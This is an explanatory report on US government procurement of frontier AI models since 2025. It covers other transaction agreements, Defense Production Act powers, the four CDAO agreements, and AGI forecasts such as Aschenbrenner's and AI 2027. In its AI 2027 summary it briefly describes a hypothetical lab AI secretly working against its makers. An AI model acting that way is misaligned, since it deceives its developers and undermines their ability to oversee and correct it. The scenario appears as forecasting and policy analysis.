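# Pentagon and federal procurement deals with frontier AI labs, 2025 and after

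## How the US government buys AI and what powers it has over suppliers

In June and July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These four American companies are called frontier labs because they develop the most capable general AI models. In the months that followed, civilian agencies got the labs' models for a dollar or less. The Pentagon has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Observers disagree about whether these deals are ordinary software purchases or an early form of state control over the labs. Much of the disagreement is about how much the government had committed itself to under procurement law, and what that law let it do to a supplier that refused its terms.

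### The buyers and their contracts

The Pentagon's buyer in 2025 was its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which exists to speed up the department's use of data and AI. The office made the awards under its own buying authority (CDAO, 2025). The central civilian buyer is the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals that other agencies can use. The two sides overlap somewhat, as the CDAO described a partnership with GSA in the same announcement to pool the whole government's buying power for AI.

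The Pentagon commits more than $300 billion a year to goods and services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*. Most of that spending follows extensive statutes and regulations, above all the Federal Acquisition Regulation. An "other transaction agreement" lets the Pentagon avoid most of these rules. It is a binding contract in the ordinary sense, but legally it is neither a procurement contract nor a grant. According to a Department of Defense presentation (2024), these agreements are meant to attract small businesses and other companies that might otherwise not deal with the Pentagon.

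Such an agreement starts with a solicitation, in which the department describes a problem and invites proposals. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires the department to use competition "to the maximum extent practicable". The project must also meet one of four conditions. The easiest for an AI lab is probably significant participation by a "nontraditional defense contractor", which means a company of any size that for at least a year has done no Pentagon work under the full federal cost accounting standards.

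The statutory definition of a prototype includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so software such as a commercial chatbot adapted to a headquarters' paperwork can count. If the department expects to spend between $100 million and $500 million on a project, including options, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that this form of agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the department must also give Congress 30 days' notice. A $200 million agreement therefore needs senior approval but no advance notice to Congress.

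The last stage, if a project reaches it, is production. If the department chose the participants by competition and they completed the prototype successfully, it may give them a production contract without a new competition, even if the original solicitation did not mention one. The department judges whether the prototype succeeded. Above $100 million, a senior official must find that the award is essential to critical national security objectives, and must tell the defense committees of Congress when making it. Being among the first prototype winners is valuable in large part because a modest pilot can lead to a large contract that rivals cannot bid on.

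The Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for its buyers, warns that other transaction agreements are not "anything goes" instruments. Spending law and the Procurement Integrity Act still apply. But unlike in an ordinary contract, the standard clauses on intellectual property, cost accounting and contract administration do not apply automatically, so the two sides negotiate those terms. Payment can follow milestones, expenses or a fixed price. Losing bidders have fewer ways to object, because the Government Accountability Office, which normally hears such protests, can review only whether the agency was entitled to use this type of agreement. A challenge in the Court of Federal Claims is also possible.

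The freedom to negotiate terms is probably the main attraction for a frontier lab. It leaves room for usage restrictions, the supplier's own rules on what its model may do, which a buyer working from standard clauses would have less reason to consider. The drawback is a thinner public record. The Congressional Research Service found that the department generally lacks authoritative data for evaluating its use of these agreements. Outsiders can identify a prototype or production agreement of this type by the "9" in the ninth position of its award number, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*.

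### Ceilings, obligations and price lists

The figure in headlines about government contracts is usually the ceiling, which is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The supplier is not guaranteed any of it. An obligation is money that the government has legally committed to pay. Suppose an agency signs a two-year agreement with an invented company, Northlake AI, with a ceiling of $50 million. On signing, the agency obligates $2 million for a first pilot. The pilot goes well, so the agency exercises an option and obligates $5 million more. Then priorities change and the agreement runs out. Northlake has earned at most $7 million of the $50 million announced in the press release, and it has no claim to the rest. The $800 million total for the 2025 awards is also a sum of ceilings, so the suppliers may receive less.

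Civilian agencies mostly buy differently, through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a very large catalog of pre-negotiated contracts. A supplier agrees on prices and terms with GSA once, and any federal agency can then place orders on those terms without starting a full procurement of its own. Being on the Schedule doesn't guarantee sales, but it saves months of work for an agency that already wants the product. A company can also get onto the Schedule through a reseller that already holds a contract. Under OneGov, the program behind the near-free AI offers of 2025, GSA likewise negotiates once for the whole government.

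### Security authorization

Even after an agency signs a contract for a language model, its officials usually can't use the model for real work until it has security authorization, because almost all language models run as cloud services and federal cloud services require it. For civilian agencies the common standard is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which sets low, moderate and high baselines based on how much harm a breach would do. An assessor checks the service against the baseline. Other agencies can reuse the result, but officials at each agency must still approve the service for their own systems.

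The Pentagon adds its own scale, called Impact Levels. Level 2 covers public and other low-risk information. Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which law or policy keeps from general release, such as personnel files or export-controlled technical data. Level 5 covers the more sensitive part of that information, as well as unclassified national security systems. Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret work needs separate arrangements.

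The government authorizes a particular service in a particular hosting environment, not the model itself. An officer may therefore be allowed to use a model through one company's government cloud but not on the model maker's public website. This puts the big cloud companies in a strong position because they built the expensive infrastructure first. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, reported that Microsoft had invested in specialized facilities for years before it got approval for Pentagon agencies to use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud at the lower levels of sensitivity. A lab with a better model but no authorized host could not have sold into that market.

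### Powers over a supplier

The government's powers over a supplier range from those of an ordinary customer to nationalization. As a customer, it can bargain or buy elsewhere. It can insist on its own standard terms, such as the right to put a model to "any lawful use" regardless of the supplier's rules. It can exclude a supplier with a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that the company endangers government systems. It can also regulate. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools on labs that do not cooperate. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system for AI models whose framework the administration had still not published in mid-October 2026. The Defense Production Act lets the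 government put its own orders ahead of everyone else's, and may also let it force a company to take orders it does not want. The most extreme power is nationalization, where the state takes ownership and control. The act originally gave the president a limited power of this kind, to requisition property, but Congress allowed it to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

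The Defense Production Act became law in 1950, during the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles remain in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize federal contracts. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including the power to gather information. The Biden administration used that power to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

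Title I of the Defense Production Act is the part that matters to a lab that does not want to sell. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the priority power from broader powers under Title I. Agencies regularly use the priority power to put government orders ahead of other customers' orders for products a company already sells, including software and IT services. Forcing a company to accept a contract, or allocating its services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary, goes much further and has little case law behind it. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War, and used these broader powers on medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but it has otherwise hardly used allocation since the 1950s.

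The act has limits even when read broadly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs otherwise without significantly disrupting the civilian market. Companies may reject a priority order for something they do not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet their regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 to approve a bill that would further restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

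The act's authority also expires unless Congress extends it, and Congress let it lapse in October and November 2025. During a lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone explains, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place priority orders under old ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), draft text for a stopgap funding law, moved the date to December 11, 2026, and the president signed that law on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

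Nobody knows whether the government could use the act to change a model or the terms on which a lab sells it. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported experts' warnings that tools this old had never been tested against frontier models. In Rozenshtein's analysis, the answer depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security have held that they can make companies accept contracts for products the companies do not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, counters that if Congress wanted to grant so large a power, it should have written it into the text, and it did not. The Supreme Court's recent decisions support Baker's argument because the Court has been skeptical of vast powers drawn from vague statutes.

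The first case is a demand that a lab drop its contractual usage restrictions without changing the model. The government would argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, stay the same. The lab would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks, without much confidence, that the breadth of the allocation language favors the government here.

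The government would have a harder case if it demanded that a lab retrain a model to remove the restrictions, because the result would look a lot like a new product. It does have a textual argument, since the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The nearest precedent favors the lab. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one federal magistrate judge refused the government's request. That dispute arose under a weaker statute, so the comparison is limited. It is also unsettled whether training a model is a form of speech that the government may not compel.

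A threat to use the act can work even if no court settles these legal questions. Refusing an order can bring criminal penalties, so a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the only known attempt to pressure a lab this way. According to Lawfare, the administration apparently gave up on using the act within days and turned to a supply-chain risk designation.

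### Commercial models in the Pentagon before June 2025

The Pentagon was using commercial language models well before it signed with the labs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the department set up Task Force Lima, which studied generative AI for almost 18 months before endorsing it as an area for investment, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. By mid-2025, the regional and functional commands, the Joint Staff and the defense secretary's office could choose among models in an Army workspace that ran on software from Ask Sage. Other staff could use models in data systems they already had, such as the analytics platform Advana and the Maven Smart System, which the contractor Palantir built.

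The labs reached classified networks through partners. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* reported in July 2025 that defense and intelligence users had access to Anthropic's Claude through Palantir, and that a version for national security agencies ran on Amazon's cloud. The Pentagon could therefore use a lab's model under a contract held by the lab's partner. The amounts were probably small. Hays counted close to $1 billion in official Pentagon contracts to AI companies over the two years to November 2024, but the recipients she named were specialist contractors, and most generative AI work still consisted of small projects and tests.

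The labs' own rules had also been an obstacle. When Google bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons. OpenAI and Meta at first barred military use of their models.

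The companies dropped most of these restrictions within about a year. OpenAI deleted its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies that November. Google removed its weapons pledge, which Hays said had "plenty of wiggle room", in February 2025. Hays gave mainly commercial reasons for the changes. Models are expensive to build and run, and defense contracts can pay for years. She added that mass layoffs after the pandemic had discouraged tech employees from protesting. Several of her sources were investors or executives with a stake in the trend, though the timing fits her account.

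Anthropic sought military customers like the other labs did, and it narrowed its limits. But from its entry into the defense market it kept prohibitions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon at first accepted both in its contract.

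## What AGI scenarios expected the government to do

Before the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements, several writers had tried to predict how the US government would react to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts. In the two best-known forecasts, the government works at least partly through contracts, even though these forecasts have a reputation for predicting nationalization. The 2025 contracts therefore don't by themselves show that the forecasts were wrong.

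### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published his essay series "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, though one passage allows for a start in late 2026. He also expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up enormously, by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

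Aschenbrenner expected the government to do very little until the danger was obvious, and then a great deal at once. The trigger might be a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system that helps novices make biological weapons, or the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. He cited as precedents the coronavirus pandemic, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks, and the atomic bomb. The government first gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting, and the full-scale effort began more than two years after Einstein's 1939 letter to the president. A few years of little government action would therefore be only weak evidence against the forecast.

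Aschenbrenner's main argument for why the government would step in was security. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He thought no private company could keep out a major intelligence service without the state's help, which would come with strict vetting, constant monitoring of staff and work in secure government facilities. He also argued that a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction needs a public chain of command, since a chief executive in sole control of it might be able to overthrow the government. He doubted that competing startups would slow down for safety when they needed to. He thought regulation might be enough if AI developed slowly, but that it was too slow for decisions that could change every week.

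Aschenbrenner was much less definite about how the labs would join. He expected "a more suave orchestration" than literal nationalization, with lab researchers on the military's payroll, though he did not rule that out. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does, and might form a joint venture with the big cloud companies and the government through "defense contracting or similar". They would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

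Aschenbrenner used Boeing mainly to show that military control need not end civilian business. Boeing built bombers with the military, then used the technology for the 707 airliner. It can sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells civilian jets freely. Aschenbrenner expected a similar split for superintelligence once the most dangerous period had passed. He noted in a footnote that private companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, so by that standard his project would leave an unprecedented amount in private hands.

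The comparison is limited because Boeing and Lockheed Martin are separate companies that compete for orders, whereas Aschenbrenner expected the labs to merge into a single effort led by the government. A contract would supply the legal form, but the government would have much more authority than a customer. He deferred the details of the arrangement, so his forecast is much firmer on the government taking charge than on how it would do so.

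Dubach (2026) recorded in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 21, 2026, no labs had merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Dubach called this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

### A Manhattan Project on paper

The Manhattan Project comparison reached Congress within months. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, urged lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*.

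The commission proposed more ordinary means. According to The Washington Times (2024), it wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, and a company is more likely to build a huge data center for a customer that has committed for longer. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI development a "DX rating", MeriTalk reported. This is the higher of two priority ratings under the Defense Production Act, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others.

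These measures would mostly have made the government a bigger and more reliable customer with a right to be served before other customers. The name "Manhattan Project" suggests a secret state laboratory, but it has some basis because the original project also relied heavily on private contractors. The commission was recommending a policy, which Congress was free to ignore, rather than predicting one.

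### Contracts in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) gave a much more detailed account of how contracts could lead to government control. It follows an invented American lab, OpenBrain, month by month, with rivals three to nine months behind. The scenario has one ending in which OpenBrain races ahead with an AI system it cannot trust and another in which it slows down. Kokotajlo and colleagues offered the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

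In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon "quietly but significantly" expands its direct contracting with OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research in late 2026, but procurement rules and bureaucracy slow the work. A footnote specifies an other transaction agreement with a DX rating, which OpenBrain announces publicly but doesn't emphasize. The writers said they were "not at all confident" of this form and had chosen it to be concrete. The Pentagon did give OpenAI a prototype other transaction agreement in June 2025, more than a year earlier than in the scenario, DefenseScoop reported.

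The contracting in the scenario happens by the end of 2026. The writers considered their forecast for that period much better grounded than what came after, because it mostly extended existing trends. The 2027 events depend on AI systems that greatly accelerate AI research, and the writers thought the pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

Nationalization first comes up in February 2027. OpenBrain shows officials its unreleased model, Agent-2, which is only slightly worse than the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies at once. Someone suggests nationalizing the company, but other cabinet officials call the idea premature. A staffer gives the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers from the tech industry warn that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president instead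 adds security requirements to OpenBrain's Pentagon contract. Soon afterwards, China steals the model, and the White House places military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team.

The contract keeps growing, and by May it requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most do, but some foreigners and people with suspect political views lose their roles or their jobs, as do employees sympathetic to AI safety, whom officials regard as potential whistleblowers. This is a large intrusion by a customer, since the government is in effect deciding who may work at a private lab, though defense contractors on classified programs already accept similar rules.

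In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest system may be working against its makers. The public is furious, and the White House also worries that the company has become too powerful. It amends the same contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, so the government helps manage the company without having bought any of it. The White House also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

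The flexible terms of other transaction agreements would suit this kind of gradual change, but the government would still need the lab to sign each amendment. In the short version of AI 2027, OpenBrain's leaders sign to stay in the president's favor. The government makes the changes through the contract, but most of the pressure comes from what the executive branch could do to a company that refused to sign.

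In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up a plan in August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise the lab's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The act might not allow this. It no longer includes the power to requisition property, so the government would probably have to rely on its allocation power. *AI 2027* expected "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted.

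The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has the government consolidate the American AGI projects with the executives' agreement. The Oversight Committee votes 6 to 4 to reassess the dangerous system, and OpenBrain's lead over China shrinks. In November 2027 the president negotiates with the leaders of the rival American labs, who accept a "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. The government then uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the top five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies accept token payments and don't sue. The enlarged committee has five to ten tech executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, and must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave.

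The merger is therefore close to what Aschenbrenner predicted, but it comes after a year of contract amendments and in only one of the two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain presses on and the government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the military. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, summarized the government's role as pulling the labs into a relationship like that of defense contractors, short of full nationalization.

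The government could also use harsher means to centralize AGI development without buying the labs. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggested that the president might use the Defense Production Act to force companies to accept contracts and to control the supply of computing power. If the government's project took enough of that supply, nobody else could train a frontier model, and the result could resemble nationalization even though every lab stayed privately owned. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that the plan's feasibility is contested, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

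### Soft nationalization and the case for control over ownership

In 2024, AI governance researchers proposed "soft nationalization" as an alternative to forecasts like Aschenbrenner's. The term covers the many ways a government can increase its control over a company's actions, its products and their uses and effects without taking full ownership. The researchers expected the government to use more of these methods as its security worries grew, and to turn to full ownership, or "total nationalization," only as a last resort.

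The argument starts from the fact that private American labs lead the field. AI will matter for military power, and Washington has long treated military and technological superiority as a top priority, so it will want influence over the labs. But taking them over would be extremely hard. The industry had attracted more than $1 trillion in private money by 2024. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over $1 trillion, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, was worth about $3 trillion. Policymakers would also fear that the country would lose its lead if the labs stopped competing.

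Proponents also hold that the government doesn't need to own a lab to get most of what it wants. It might want a say over cyber operations and weapons, and a way to deny the technology to China, but care little about how a lab sells writing software to businesses. Rules and contracts aimed at those few concerns would cost less than buying the company and wouldn't interfere with the rest of its business.

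The researchers sorted the possible levers into thirteen sets. The table gives a mild and a strong example from each.

| What the government would influence | Mild lever | Strong lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the lab | Data on usage and incidents | Permanent government liaisons inside the lab |
| Management | Official advisers to the leadership | Government choice of executives |
| Joint projects | One-off contracts | Merger of lab teams into a federal agency |
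| Development | Reports on large training runs | Ban on some research |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | Government as sole distributor |
| Uses | Reports on how customers use models | Government decisions on every use |
| Computing power | Register of chips and clusters | Public ownership of major clusters |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers |
| Research and information | Classification of some findings | Government ownership of intellectual property |
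| Cybersecurity | Reports of breaches | Mandatory outside audits |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
| Shares | Minority stake | Full buyout |
| Profits | Limits on shifting profits abroad | Caps on investors' returns |

Three hypothetical scenarios show how the US government might combine these levers. In 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of top researchers, and the government limits where key staff may work and travel. In 2029, after a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous drones, the government requires security clearances and military work at the labs and puts its own representatives on their boards. In 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design viruses that target chosen groups of people, and the government buys the company outright. This is the strongest intervention of the three, but a small startup with one dangerous technique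 is far easier to buy than Google.

Critics replied that these legal and financial obstacles matter only while officials see AI as a fairly normal technology. If the government came to believe that superintelligence was near and might be uncontrollable, it would find a way around them, and might end up nationalizing the labs in all but name. This seems right, though incomplete, and is close to Aschenbrenner's own view. Proponents answered that officials would probably take several years to become that worried. In the meantime they would try milder measures, and how well those worked would help determine whether a takeover followed. The two sides disagree mostly about how quickly official opinion would change.

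Another objection is that the term "soft nationalization" covers too much. Most American industries face inspections and reporting rules, and many companies sell to the government, but few people would call them nationalized. The framework's proponents conceded that the label fits poorly when the government uses only one of the milder levers. A Pentagon contract is one of the mildest levers on the list, so it is weak evidence of soft nationalization until its terms are known.

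### Five questions for judging integration

Five questions help show how closely a contract or other government measure has tied a lab to the state. They need separate answers because a lab can be fully private and still lose control over its staff or its model.

1. Who owns the lab? Ownership is the easiest thing to check. The government can hold a minority stake, or a "golden share", a special share with a veto over major decisions. It can take a majority, as it did with General Motors in 2009, or buy a whole company. But share registers can mislead. OpenBrain still has valuable private equity after the merger in *AI 2027*, when officials already sit on the committee that governs it.

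2. Who directs what the lab builds? Any customer can order an adapted version of an existing product. The state has gone further if it decides which model the lab trains next, or can stop a training run. The share of the lab's researchers and computing power that goes to government work is useful evidence here. A $200 million ceiling could be a very large sum to a startup and still be too small to change the plans of a company that spends billions on computing.

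3. Who decides how the model is used? Besides writing usage restrictions, a lab can train the model to refuse certain requests. The government can accept these limits, or insist on any lawful use. Control over use can change hands without any change in ownership or in the lab's research plans, so this is probably where a dispute between a lab and the Pentagon would show up first.

4. Does the state see unreleased models? In *AI 2027*, about 50 officials belong to the small group that knows what Agent-2 can do, alongside some 200 OpenBrain researchers. Britain has an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so London learns nothing. The wording of an access agreement therefore matters a lot. Testing a finished model shortly before its launch also gives officials much less warning than regular access during development.

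5. What would it cost either side to leave? A lab that walks away loses revenue, and perhaps also official goodwill. OpenBrain hopes for help with security and red tape, and for federal action to override state laws or slow its competitors. For the government, the cost depends on how deeply it has built a model into its work and whether another supplier can replace it. A lab with a large lead has more bargaining power than one of four similar suppliers. Its employees may have some too, since the White House in the scenario keeps a chief executive it distrusts once the staff object.

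## The four defense agreements of mid-2025

The CDAO used nearly the same wording in all four of its agreements with the frontier labs, and committed just under $2 million to each company at signing. Little else was publicly known until September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described the terms in detail, based on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the news site had obtained by suing the Pentagon. The labs had agreed to provide a good deal of advice along with their models.

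### The awards

The first award went to OpenAI, listed as "OpenAI Public Sector LLC" in the Department of Defense's daily announcement of larger contracts, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). OpenAI was to develop prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the department's office and business work. The two sides fixed the price in advance instead of having the Pentagon reimburse OpenAI's costs. The department expected most of the work to take place around Washington and to finish in July 2026.

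A CDAO official promised partnerships with other labs within weeks in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. On July 14 the Pentagon announced three more agreements in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025*, with almost the same description of the work.

| Lab | Name on the agreement | Agreement number | Announced | Obligated at signing | End date on record |
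|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | $1,999,998 | June 15, 2027 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 14, 2025 | $1,999,998 | July 14, 2027 |

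AIQ Phase is almost certainly the name under which xAI holds its award. The Pentagon's July 14 list does not mention xAI, but the CDAO announced the same day that its four awards had gone to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) reports that xAI announced its contract that day too. After the other three companies are matched to their agreements, only AIQ Phase's remains, and it has the same ceiling and the next number in the series. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, a page from a commercial database of federal contract records, describes the project as a "Frontier AI AIQ prototype" in San Francisco. Neither the list nor the database entry names AIQ Phase's owner, so the identification is an inference from these matching details. A search of contract records for "xAI" alone could easily miss the award.

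The public sources disagree about how long the agreements last. The Pentagon expected all four projects to finish in July 2026, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement. HigherGov's entries for Google and Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* and *HQ08832590014*, also list two-year terms, as does the entry for AIQ Phase. OpenAI's agreement was due to end in June 2026, but contracting officials later extended it by a year, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. Perhaps the CDAO wanted the first prototypes within a year and reserved the second year for later work.

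All four database entries classify the awards as competed and as having significant participation by a nontraditional contractor. Google can count as nontraditional despite its earlier work with the Navy and the Air Force, because a company can sell the military a lot of commercial software without coming under the full cost accounting standards. The "competed" label will matter if the Pentagon wants to move a lab straight to a production contract. The entries don't give the number of bidders, so they don't show whether any other AI company applied and lost.

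They also don't explain how xAI came to be included. Parham, a former CDAO technical lead for generative AI who had helped negotiate its deals, told NBC News that the planning had not included xAI before he left, and that the award "kind of came out of nowhere". Days before the announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted a string of antisemitic messages that the company struggled to stop. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had recently led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

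In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent the Pentagon a letter, which her office summarized in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). She asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, whether DOGE had reviewed it, and what exactly xAI would do. She also saw no sign that the agreement limited how Musk could use national security data, or data about his competitors, outside the contract. Parham's account is decent evidence that xAI joined late but much weaker evidence of favoritism, because the CDAO could have had ordinary reasons, such as wanting more competition, to add a fourth supplier after he left. The CDAO gave no reasons in its announcement for choosing any particular company.

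### Stated purposes

The CDAO said it wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which an AI system carries out a chain of tasks largely by itself. Doug Matty, who headed the office, expected to use commercial AI in warfighting, intelligence and business systems. The office also wanted to help the companies understand national security needs better, so it announced from the start that it and the labs would exchange information.

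The office may also have wanted to run a prominent contract to improve its chances of survival. Breaking Defense reported that it had important posts unfilled after the change of administration and was rumored to face cuts or a merger with other Pentagon innovation offices.

OpenAI (2025) described a mostly administrative project that included getting health care to service members and their families, looking through data on weapons programs and purchases, and "proactive cyber defense". It added that every use had to comply with its usage policies, and an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these prohibited the development or use of weapons. The Pentagon's own description put warfighting first, which a reader of OpenAI's announcement alone would not have expected. The two accounts are compatible, because the Pentagon counts planning and supplying an operation as warfighting, and a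 model can help with both without being part of a weapon.

Anthropic was more open about the military side. It planned to work with the department to find where AI could help most, then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning existing models trained further on the department's own material. It would also help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and exchange technical findings and performance data with them. Anthropic said that democracies needed to keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse of AI, and that its safety testing and usage policies made its models suitable for sensitive work.

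In *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, Kelly (2025), who runs Google's federal sales, listed what the company had to offer besides a model: the specialized AI chips it designs, its Agentspace product for running AI agents, and its data centers across the mainland United States. Kelly added that one of Google's cloud systems had recently been authorized at Impact Level 6, for data up to Secret. This authorization made Google less dependent than the other labs on a partner with an approved cloud.

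xAI offered custom models for national security, engineers who would work at the customer's site, and models for classified environments, according to GovCon Wire. These were features of a new product line called Grok for Government that xAI launched on the same day, so they don't show what the CDAO had actually ordered.

### The money

The CDAO obligated $7,999,992 across the four agreements when it signed them, 1% of their combined $800 million ceiling. Headlines such as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reflected the ceilings. NBC News reported that each agreement also had a $2 million floor, with anything above that depending on how the partnership went. The initial obligation, which came from the research and testing budget, was therefore roughly equal to the combined guaranteed minimum.

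A small first payment doesn't by itself mean that the Pentagon had little interest, because later orders show how much it wants to buy. Such payments are common in defense contracting. In the same July 14 list, the Department of Defense announced a maintenance contract worth up to $464 million for an Air Force base in Oklahoma, with $15,000 obligated at signing. In June it had committed about $8.8 million, or 0.4%, of a $2.18 billion ceiling for new electronics in training aircraft.

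At first there was some reason to think OpenAI would be paid quickly. Its agreement was due to finish in about a year, and Breaking Defense contrasted it with other large Pentagon technology contracts that spread over many years and guarantee only a small part of the advertised sum. To spend anything like $200 million by July 2026, the department would have had to order a lot of work quickly.

By March 31, 2026, more than nine months after signing, OpenAI's total in the HigherGov entry had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. Contracting officials had also extended the agreement by a year, so the extra dollar probably served some administrative purpose. With so little growth, OpenAI's agreement had turned out much like the contracts Breaking Defense had compared it with.

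The figure is harder to interpret because OpenAI and the Pentagon had expanded their agreement in February 2026, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Either the added work brought no new money under this agreement, or the Pentagon recorded the money elsewhere, or the database was out of date. The entry also lists Las Vegas as the place of performance, although the Pentagon had announced that OpenAI would do most of the work around Washington. The responsible agency is the office of the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, who threatened uncooperative labs with export controls.

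The entries for Google, Anthropic and AIQ Phase still listed the original $1,999,998 in mid-August 2025. They were only a month old then, so they can't show whether the CDAO later gave those companies more money.

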